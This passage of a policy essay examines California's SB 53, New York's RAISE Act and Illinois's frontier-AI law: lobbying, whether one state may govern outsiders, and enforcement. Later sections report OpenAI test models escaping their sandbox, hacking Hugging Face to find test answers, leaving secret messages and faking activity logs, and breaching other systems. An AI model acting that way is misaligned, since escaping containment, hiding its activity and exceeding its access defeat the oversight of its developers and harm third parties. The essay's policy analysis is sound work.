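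The RAISE Act is the most troubling case, because the largest changes came after the public votes. Legislators passed it despite what City & State New York's *Albany Agenda* (2025) described as "intense, last-minute lobbying by billionaire-backed tech companies". The bill then went to Hochul. Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) described a veto override as unlikely, because Democrats had lost their two-thirds majority in the Senate. This put the sponsors in a weak bargaining position, even though many Republicans had also voted for the bill.

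The negotiation that followed weakened the bill considerably by removing its ban on release and its duty to report a theft of model weights before anyone is hurt. It also added registration and a state office to oversee large developers, and lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe. Hochul had complained that the bill was too vague, and she may have sincerely thought so. Voters had little chance to judge, however, because the negotiations were private. They could compare the two texts afterward, but they could not see which requests came from companies or what Hochul had refused.

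### When lobbying undermines the public's choice

Lobbying does not by itself make a law undemocratic. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and legislators who regulate a technical industry need to hear from people who understand it. An engineer who explains that a reporting deadline would interrupt an emergency response gives them useful information, even if her employer also wants less paperwork.

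A company's influence becomes a problem when it depends on advantages that others cannot counter. Frontier developers know much more about their models than legislators do, so a legislator may have no way to check a claim that a requirement is unworkable. Money can give a company a similar advantage if a politician fears a campaign like the one against Bores. If a company makes its case in private, its opponents cannot reply to its arguments.

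The Illinois law meets these standards fairly well. The main supporters and opponents testified in public, and the legislature kept the audit over TechNet's objections. The case is weaker because the two best-known developers supported the bill throughout, so legislators never had to choose between the public and the whole industry. California's process took longer and left a detailed public record of each version. New York's final negotiation was the hardest for the public to follow, although the legislature's later vote on the amendment partly made up for this.

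Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told reporters that the Illinois requirements were modest compared with the technology, and worried that such laws might be "locked in as the long-term norm". The history of stricter bills gives some support to that worry. Legislatures in California and New York voted to restrict the release of dangerous models, in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Large technology companies lobbied against both bills, and each state's governor prevented the restriction from lasting. Newsom and Hochul had won statewide elections, so their decisions also had democratic authority. But because elected legislators in both states had voted for stricter rules, it is hard to argue that the current laws are as strict as voters would accept.

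## The objection that one state governs people who cannot vote in it

Kevin Frazier makes a democratic objection to state AI laws that does not depend on his constitutional argument against them. He wrote in The Regulatory Review that when states cast themselves as national saviors, they "effectively disenfranchise millions of Americans" who had no part in choosing the legislators. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he argues that political authority depends on the consent of the governed. A company that changes how it trains a model to satisfy one state changes the model for the whole country. Americans can then move to any state and still live "under the thumbs of state legislators" whom they cannot vote out.

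Kevin Frazier argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that a large population doesn't give a state any more authority over outsiders (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). He pointed out that Virginia had about 20 percent of the nation's people at the Founding but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. California, New York and Illinois together have about the same share today.

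The complaint is that a California rule can deny Texans a policy they voted for. "Disenfranchise" is not literally accurate, because no Texan lost a vote when California enacted SB 53. Suppose most Texans want companies to release new models quickly and with few formalities, and they elect legislators who agree. If a California rule changes how companies build those models, Texans get the California version anyway, and they cannot punish the officials responsible. Frazier mentions a possible legal version of this complaint, based on the Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government to every state, but concedes that it has mostly been confined to law reviews.

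### A warning in a 1938 truck case

The Supreme Court raised a related worry in *South Carolina State Highway Department v. Barnwell Brothers, Inc.* (1938). The Court upheld a South Carolina law that barred trucks from the state's highways if they were wider than 90 inches or weighed more than 20,000 pounds loaded. Every other state allowed 96 inches, and at least 85 percent of the trucks in interstate traffic exceeded both of South Carolina's limits. But Justice Harlan Stone explained in a footnote why courts look harder at some state laws than at others. People inside the state who are hurt by a law can complain to their representatives and vote against them, but Stone wrote that these "political restraints" are unlikely to work when the burden falls mainly on outsiders.

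The Court upheld South Carolina's law partly because it also applied to the many truckers and shippers inside the state. Stone called this a safeguard against abuse, because local truckers who disliked the limit could fight it in the legislature, and any relief they won would also help truckers from Georgia.

Stone predicted that legislators will be careless with other people's money, which may be true of one state and false of another. Frazier instead objects to one state governing another's residents, even if it does so carefully. To assess his objection, we need to know who is entitled to a say in a law.

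### Who should have a say

Political theorists call this the boundary problem and have proposed two main answers. One is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code and a maxim they translate as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all".

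The philosopher Robert Goodin, its best-known modern defender, argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that geography was only ever a stand-in for what matters, which is how often, how deeply, how widely and how certainly people's lives interact. Neighbors once interacted far more than strangers did, so it made sense for them to vote together. Now that people far apart affect each other so much, he thinks the right to vote should extend beyond a state's borders.

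The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone a law binds, rather than everyone it affects. Beckman, in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, builds a general theory of democratic inclusion on this principle, asking who is in practice subject to an authority, whether a state, a workplace or a social club. The principle can also justify taking votes away, as when López-Guerra (2005), in *Should Expatriates Vote?*, argues that letting citizens who have moved abroad vote is essentially incompatible with democratic ideals because they mostly no longer live under the laws they would be choosing.

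Both principles have critics. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule available, but he recognized that it could extend the vote far beyond a country's borders. According to Fung and Gray, a friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* considers several reasons why being affected might entitle someone to a vote and rejects them all. The all-subjected principle, by contrast, can exclude people who are seriously harmed. If a foreign factory poisons someone's river, the principle gives that person no vote in the foreign country as long as its government never gives them an order.

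### Four people and one California law

The principles lead to different conclusions about SB 53. Consider a nurse in Fresno, an engineer on a work visa at a San Francisco developer, a Texan who uses ChatGPT every day, and a shopkeeper in Lagos who would be a victim if someone used a model to start a pandemic.

| Person | Does SB 53 affect her? | Does California law bind her? | Can she vote in California? | Can she vote for Congress? |
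|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in Fresno | Yes, as a user and possible victim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer on a visa | Yes, more than most people | Yes | No | No |
| User in Texas | Yes, as a user and possible victim | No | No | Yes |
| Shopkeeper in Lagos | Possibly, as a victim | No | No | No |

Both principles support a vote for the engineer and for the nurse, who already has one. The engineer lives under California law, and SB 53 shapes her work and protects her if she reports a danger, but she cannot vote because she isn't a citizen. Moving the decision to Congress would not give her a vote.

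If being affected is enough, the Texan has a claim to a say. But under the all-subjected principle, she has no more claim to vote in Sacramento than a Californian has to vote in Austin, because California does not order her to do anything. Frazier blurs this difference by describing Texans as under a legislator's thumb, since a California legislator may influence the product a Texan buys but cannot fine her.

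Whether the shopkeeper has a claim to a say in SB 53 depends on what "affected" means. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually affect a person's interests, or whether a probable or possible effect is enough. A pandemic that began with an AI model is very unlikely in any one year, so the shopkeeper is only possibly affected. If a possible effect is enough, most of the world has a claim to a say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

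The all-subjected principle supports Frazier most strongly in a case the table omits, that of a person who runs a frontier developer in Texas. California law binds her company, but she cannot vote there. Goodin makes a similar point about countries, which increasingly apply their criminal laws to foreigners abroad. He argues that if a state claims to bind outsiders, they gain a claim to vote on its laws even under the all-subjected principle. On this reasoning, California and Illinois owe a say to more outsiders than New York does, because their laws impose their main duties without stating that a developer must have a link to the state.

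### Decisions by companies also affect outsiders

Frazier needs something like the all-affected principle to help the ordinary Texan, but the situation without any state law also violates that principle. Fung and Gray note that several theorists apply it to companies and even individuals as well as governments. They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. In the novel, Texas is too libertarian to stop him and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice, so he alone decides whether to change everyone's weather.

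An unregulated frontier developer is in a similar position. Its executives decide which dangers to test for and when a model is safe enough to release. Those decisions affect the Texan and the shopkeeper at least as much as SB 53 does, and neither of them chose the executives. Likewise, if Texas decided to leave a dangerous laboratory alone, Californians would share the risk without a vote in Texas.

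Frazier proposes a partly private alternative. He suggests that companies may be better laboratories for policy than states, perhaps with "regulatory sandboxes", in which a state relaxes its rules for companies that share information about how a product performs. He admits that private governance tends to succeed only in competitive markets. A customer who dislikes how OpenAI behaves can switch to a competitor, which gives her some influence without a vote. But the shopkeeper may not be a customer of any AI company, and switching would not protect her if the model she had rejected caused the pandemic.

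This doesn't prove that California may govern Texans. A Texan who has no say in either California's legislature or a company's board may reasonably object to being governed by both. Still, it is better for some of the affected people to have a say than for none to. About 39 million Californians, who use the same models and face much the same dangers, had some influence on SB 53 through their representatives, while the public has no comparable influence on a company's board. The all-affected principle therefore only weakly supports striking down a state law without replacing it, but strongly supports replacing it with a federal one. It would support an international rule even more strongly, since Congress does not represent people in other countries.

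States could also give outsiders a smaller role. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote, for example if they can speak at a hearing or officials must review how a decision affects them. New York's oversight office could invite comments from users in other states before making a rule and publish its replies. That would not satisfy Frazier, but it would be an easy way to find out whether the rule would cause trouble elsewhere.

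### How a rule spreads through markets

One state's rule can change what people buy in other states even if no official enforces it there. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car exhaust, and its market was too large for carmakers to ignore. A company that has paid to meet a strict standard also has a reason to want it adopted elsewhere, because its competitors will then have to pay too. Congress later brought the national standards closer to California's.

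The law professor Anu Bradford described a similar process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), which explains how the European Union's rules spread to countries outside it. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, for example, Apple put one on iPhones worldwide. Bradford lists five conditions for this to happen:

- The government controls access to a large market.
- It has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
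- It wants stricter rules than other governments do.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to its consumers.
- Companies cannot cheaply make one version for that market and another for everyone else.

California easily meets the market-size condition. Its capacity to enforce is less certain because its officials have little experience with frontier models. Its rules are stricter than those of states with no frontier law, but so far they mostly require companies to publish and report.

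Whether companies can avoid a state's rules by moving depends on what the state regulates. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* observes that companies train models in data centers around the United States and beyond, and that a finished model's files have no fixed location. If a state regulated only the training inside its borders, companies would therefore soon do less of it there. Customers are much less mobile, so a state has more power if it bases its rules on sales to its residents.

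Frontier models meet the condition about separate versions better than most products do, at least in the first stage of training. "Whereas a pig is a pig", Frazier told the subcommittee, a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's. A rule about what data a company may use in that first stage would meet nearly all of Bradford's conditions, so a single large state could set such a rule for the whole country. Frazier fears this, and he is right that it would give the state unusual power over outsiders.

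SB 53 contains no such rule. It can require a change that affects Texas only by holding a company to a promise the company chose to make in its own safety framework.

Bradford also distinguishes the de facto Brussels effect, in which a rule spreads through companies, from the de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments copy it. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. New Yorkers have little basis for saying that California disenfranchised them this way, because their own legislators voted for the copy and can repeal it. The democratic objection applies only where a company responds to one state's law by changing its product in a state that made a different choice.

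### Who pays for a state's rule

The force of Stone's worry about weak political restraints depends on whom a frontier law burdens. Part of the burden falls on the developers' owners and staff, and the rest falls on users, who may wait longer or pay more for a model. Users live in every state, so a California legislator who made ChatGPT worse for Texans would also make it worse for her own constituents. Local users therefore give Texans some protection, as local truckers did for truckers from Georgia.

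The developers' costs are less evenly spread, because most of the companies are based in California, and this could bias a legislature. Suppose a rule costs $300 million a year, $200 million of it to developers' owners and staff and $100 million to users across the country. It prevents $250 million in harm, also spread across the country. The rule is a bad one, because the country loses $50 million.

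Illinois has about 4 percent of the country's population. If it bears 1 percent of the developers' costs, its residents pay $6 million and gain $10 million, so its legislators have a reason to pass the rule. California has about 12 percent of the population. If it bears 60 percent of the developers' costs, its residents pay $132 million and gain $30 million, so its legislators have a reason to reject the rule. They would have a reason to reject it even if it prevented $1 billion in harm and was plainly good for the country, because California's share of the benefit would be only $120 million.

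The developers' cost shares are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A state without developers may regulate too much and California too little. Critics usually raise the disenfranchisement objection against California because of its size, but Stone's political restraints should work best there. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 after industry lobbying suggests that they do.

New York is a harder case for Stone's theory. Most of the developers are based outside the state, but the RAISE Act still lost its ban on release. Companies can send lobbyists and campaign money to another state even though their employees cannot vote there, so the outsiders who bear the largest costs still have influence. That influence does little to protect the Texan, however. A company shares her interest in getting new models quickly and cheaply, but not fully her interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since many of the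 losses would fall on other people.

### Entering a market and choosing a state's law

Supporters of the state laws can reply that nobody forces a developer to do business in New York. People accept similar authority when they travel. A Texan who drives to Los Angeles must obey California's speed limits, although she had no part in setting them, and she can avoid them by staying home.

This is a fair answer to the company if the law applies because the company sells in the state. It is weaker in California and Illinois, where a company might still owe duties after it withdrew. Staying out is also harder for a company than for the driver, because the three states make up so much of the American AI market. The reply also doesn't answer the objection of the Texan user, who never chose to enter California. If one state's rule changes the model she uses, that happens because a company chose to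 sell to other people.

Corporate law offers a stronger precedent for one state setting national rules. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies by revenue are incorporated in Delaware, which has about a million people. If a shareholder in Ohio believes that the directors of one of those companies have cheated her, whether she can win generally depends on Delaware law. Few people call this tyranny, but a company chooses where to incorporate and can later move, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. Only one state's law governs a company's internal affairs at a time, whereas a frontier developer is subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. The Delaware case shows that Americans tolerate national rules from a small state when companies and their investors can leave, but it gives less support to rules that a company cannot escape by moving.

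California's car emissions rules look more like the frontier laws, since they apply to cars sold in the state wherever the manufacturer is based. Frazier acknowledges the resemblance but argues that AI is different because delaying it could deny people "the greatest driver of human flourishing we've yet to develop". That may be a reason to want better rules, but it doesn't show that one state lacks the authority to make them.

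The more important difference is that Congress authorized California's role. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver, and in 1977 it let other states adopt California's standards. Members of Congress from Texas took part in both decisions. Congress can also revisit those decisions. In 2025 it passed resolutions, which President Trump signed, to revoke three of California's waivers, and California sued to restore them.

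No federal statute gives California a role in AI comparable to the one the 1967 law gave it in car emissions. But California adopted its first exhaust standards before that law, and Congress singled out the state because it had already acted. This history supports letting a state act first and Congress decide later whether to approve, though it does not show that Congress has approved SB 53.

### Whether Congress's silence is consent

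Texans can vote for members of Congress, and Congress could pass a law overriding SB 53. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that states may act first and leave Congress to step in. If so, Texans already have a say through their representatives, who have debated overriding state AI laws but have so far left them in place.

Silence can be good evidence of consent when objecting is easy. The Senate does much of its routine business by unanimous consent, which lets a single senator stop a proposal by objecting. Opponents of SB 53 have a much harder task, because they need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Members of Congress may have left the law alone because they approve of it, cannot agree on a replacement, or have not thought much about it.

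The Senate's lopsided vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws shows that it did not want to block those laws on the terms proposed. The vote is better evidence of the Senate's view than silence would have been, but senators cannot have been approving SB 53, which Newsom signed almost three months later. Some may also have disliked the moratorium's link to broadband money or the absence of federal rules to replace the state ones.

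Congress has explicitly consented to state regulation before. In the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, it declared that state regulation of insurance was in the public interest and that its silence should not be a barrier to such regulation. The Supreme Court has said that Congress must be "unmistakably clear" before its action can authorize a state law that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause. Frazier is therefore right that states should not treat "congressional silence as permission". But silence does not prohibit states from regulating either, and in *Barnwell* the Court refused to make South Carolina follow standards that Congress could have adopted but had not.

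Congress's inaction disadvantages someone whether or not state laws can take effect without its approval. If state laws stand until Congress acts, Texans who object must build a national coalition to remove a California law that passed the state legislature by a simple majority. Requiring approval from Congress would shift that burden to Californians, who would need a national coalition to get any protection at all, and companies would make the decisions in the meantime.

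Congress's power to override state laws gives Texans a way to change another state's law, which is part of what makes a law democratically legitimate, but it doesn't give them a fair share in making that law. The reply also leaves out everyone abroad and about four million Americans in Washington, D.C., and the territories, who have no voting member of Congress.

### Reversing the states

Many people are more comfortable with one state setting national rules when they like the rules. A good way to check for this bias is to imagine a state with the opposite views using the same power.

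Suppose Texas decided that developers were too cautious. Some companies remove material on dangerous biology from the data they use in the first stage of training, so that the model never learns it. Texas could forbid this for any model sold in the state, arguing that the removal makes models less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. A developer could not afford to repeat the first stage for Texas alone, so it might include the material in the model it sold everywhere. A supporter of SB 53 in San Francisco would then be exposed to a model she considered more dangerous, because of a law passed by legislators she could not vote against.

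She would probably object, and she might say the cases differ because California's law protects outsiders while the Texas law endangers them. But Texas legislators would say they were protecting outsiders too, since slower vaccine research could lead to deaths in every state. The two sides disagree about which policy is better. Being right about that might justify a policy, but it would not give either state's voters authority over the other's. If she rejects the Texas law because she had no vote on it, she should also reject a California rule that dictated the contents of training data.

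She can still defend SB 53 without contradicting herself, because its main duties do not dictate how a company trains a model. The fair comparison would be a Texas law requiring developers to publish whether they removed biological material and how much usefulness the model lost. She might find that law annoying or slanted, but it would not change the model she used. A developer could comply with both that law and SB 53, and California could still ignore the information or pass its own law in response.

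Disclosure can still put pressure on a company. If a published framework showed that a developer did little testing, customers might leave and the developer might test more, which would affect Texans too. But that pressure would come from people, including customers in Texas, who had read the framework and made up their own minds. The Illinois audit requirement similarly leaves other states free to decide what a company's safety plan should contain, or whether to require one.

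A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, leaves other states with fewer choices. If California's ban applied everywhere, Texas could not make the model available to its residents by passing its own law. If the ban applied only in California, Texas could still allow the model, but a developer that could not sell to Californians might decide it was no longer worth training, in which case California's ban would keep it from Texans too. Supporters of such a ban would have to accept that Texas could use the same power to block the release of a model they want, or explain why only Congress should have that power.

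## Whether a state can enforce its law against a large developer

To enforce its law against a large developer, a state has to discover that the company broke it, prove the violation, persuade a court to impose a penalty, and get the company to change its behavior. California has been able to enforce its law for almost a year. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so no company could have broken them yet.

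### What each state has to work with

| Step | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of a violation | Published documents, reports to the Office of Emergency Services, employees and the public | Published documents, registration, and reports to DIGIT | Published documents, registration, reports to two agencies, employees, and auditors from 2028 |
| Prove it | Attorney general's investigators and subpoenas | Attorney general; DIGIT may require further reports by rule | Attorney general, with auditors' findings from 2028 |
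| Impose a penalty | Attorney general sues for up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general sues for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations | Attorney general sues for a civil penalty |
| Change conduct | Court orders under older, general laws | The same, plus the rule that large developers must register to operate | Same as New York |

California's Office of Emergency Services, best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, has a cybersecurity center that runs a confidential portal where developers file their reports and anyone else can report an incident, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review what developers send, but only the attorney general can seek penalties. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General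 Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Neither source gives staffing or budget figures.

New York and Illinois have steadier funding because their laws require large developers to pay for administering them. New York's DIGIT is also part of the state's financial regulator, which has long experience supervising companies that know more about their business than it does. New York's new research center and the AI unit in its attorney general's office could help with technical evidence. Illinois will rely more on auditors, although each developer hires and pays its own.

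### The size of the fines

A California penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum fine equals roughly 11 minutes of revenue. For a company that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, it equals about 17 and a half hours.

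Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Even $10 million would have been less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue.

Revenue is only a rough guide to deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break a rule would compare the likely fine with what it stands to gain. For the fine alone to make a violation unprofitable,

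fine > gain from the violation ÷ chance of a penalty

Suppose a company can earn an extra $20 million by skipping two weeks of testing that it promised in its safety framework, and the state has a one in four chance of catching and penalizing it. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $80 million. California could reach that sum only by proving at least 80 violations, and the penalty section has no rule for counting them. If a company runs a model without its promised monitoring for 30 days, a court could find one violation or 30. New York's higher maximum of $3 million for later violations helps a little, but Anthropic takes in that much revenue in 34 minutes.

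### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

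*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's answer that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). OpenAI said this model did not combine the two. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, relying instead on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

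The dispute shows both the value of SB 53 and the difficulty of enforcing it. The Midas Project could make its case from documents OpenAI had published, so disclosure helped outsiders spot a possible violation. But a court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they might treat a framework the same way, though none has yet had to interpret one. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might reduce the penalty without excusing the company. The state would then need its own experts to argue about the model's autonomy.

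The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and the outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Associated Press's November account of OpenAI's legal troubles mentions no penalty under SB 53. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date" whether any company was complying with the law.

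### Whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

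Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had reported injuries or catastrophic damage, so the incident could qualify only as deception by a model. To show that it qualified, the state would have to establish three things.

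One legal test is whether the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) left this question open because nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Strong evidence of deception came in late August, when the research nonprofit METR reported that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

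The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception.

Finally, the deception must have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest element to meet, because the damage was small and a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the law's listed routes to catastrophe include a cyberattack without human supervision and an escape from the developer's control, and these models did both. Together with the August findings, this makes a fairly good case that the incident was reportable. Snow testified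 before those findings appeared. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which does not settle whether this one was.

Even under a wider definition, a developer that monitors its models badly would discover fewer incidents and so owe fewer reports, because its 15 days to report begin when it discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. Victims can also report incidents through the state's portal, but Hugging Face did not know at first whose models had attacked it.

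OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53. Senator Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident.

### *People v. OpenAI*

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. No court has yet ruled on any of his allegations.

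In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI used an environment it had not secured to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. He claims that hundreds of agents, meaning copies of a model acting on their own, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

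Bonta's office has called the July attack one of at least 80 incidents. The number comes from OpenAI, which told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has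 identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

Both accounts of OpenAI's openness can be partly true, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold what an investigator asks for. The suit may resolve this better than the subpoenas did. In a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is weaker as a legal defense, since competitors doing the same thing doesn't excuse a company. It could still help OpenAI argue that even careful developers cannot yet prevent these incidents.

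### The laws behind the suit

Bonta makes two claims, neither directly under SB 53. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a condition that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. He asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly, give up related profits, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

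SB 53 could still become relevant to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include its published framework, the same conduct would also violate SB 53.

The older laws have clear advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, while under the Unfair Competition Law a court can also order a company to stop an unlawful practice or block one it proposes, as the California Attorney General explained in a complaint against Hyundai. The fines under the older laws can also be large. It takes 400 violations at $2,500 each to reach $1 million, but courts have often counted a misleading statement once for each person who received it. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court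 upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. For Anthropic that would be more than two days of revenue. To win a similar penalty against OpenAI, Bonta would have to show that its safety assurances were likely to mislead a similarly large audience, perhaps ChatGPT users.

The nuisance claim is less predictable. California's courts have gone further than most in applying nuisance law to companies' products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Bonta likewise stresses what OpenAI knew. But the July attack hit one company, while lead paint was in many houses, so OpenAI can argue that this was a private injury for which Hugging Face could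 sue. Bonta answers that the next escape puts anything connected to the internet at risk.

The court will also have to weigh the harm against the social value of what OpenAI was doing. The company has a serious argument, because nobody can tell how dangerous a model is without testing it, and a ruling that made tests costly might lead developers to run fewer. Bonta can reply that he objects only to how OpenAI ran the test.

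If California's attorney general wins, OpenAI may have to monitor its models and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 requires such measures only if a company has promised them. A judge would then impose a safety standard that the legislature left out of the statute, and OpenAI's models would change for users in every state. Defenders of the suit can say that the legislature wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly to cover new kinds of business, and that voters elect the attorney general. Still, a statute would give the public a better chance to debate the standard beforehand. Congress might not stop such suits even if it replaced SB 53, because the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws.

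### Pressure without a penalty

Officials in states with no frontier law have also put pressure on OpenAI. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent the company a letter on behalf of a coalition of attorneys general, faulting it for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. The coalition called on OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI did not have to comply, but each attorney general can sue under a state consumer protection law.

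California also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, which Bonta signed when the company restructured in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. The e-commerce news site Shopifreaks reports this in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report. If OpenAI broke those commitments, the state might be able to enforce the agreement without relying on SB 53.

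A false statement about safety can cost a company more than the statutory fine. Business customers who relied on it may sue, and so may investors, especially once the developer sells shares to the public. Damage to the company's reputation matters too, but is hard to measure. After July, but before Bonta sued, OpenAI tightened its safeguards, let outsiders investigate and asked for a stricter law. It may have acted because it was alarmed by what its models had done, wanted to keep its customers, or expected legal trouble.

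California has a financial reason to be lenient with large AI developers. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows that the state is still willing to act, but its dependence on this money might make officials more reluctant to seek an order that would drive a company away.

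### What voters can learn

Even if California enforced SB 53's reporting rules perfectly, the public would learn little from them, because the law exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and employees' reports of wrongdoing from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

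There are good reasons to keep developers' reports confidential. A report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and a company that expects its report to be published will probably write less. But voters also need to know whether a law is working and whether officials are doing their jobs, and they cannot use confidential reports to judge either.

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must produce one on reports from employees. Both may contain only anonymized, combined information. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. With perhaps a dozen companies covered, any detailed description could identify one of them, so officials will be tempted to write very little. If the California incident report mentioned three cases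 of deception by models, readers could not tell whether three companies had one case each or one company had all three. Only the second would suggest that the attorney general should look into a particular developer.

The reports may also be thin, since the law requires little more than a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have wanted to know after the July attack, such as how hard the environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They recommend giving agencies the power to investigate and demand more detail. They also criticize some state laws for limiting the sharing of the internal-use summaries, which they think are much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

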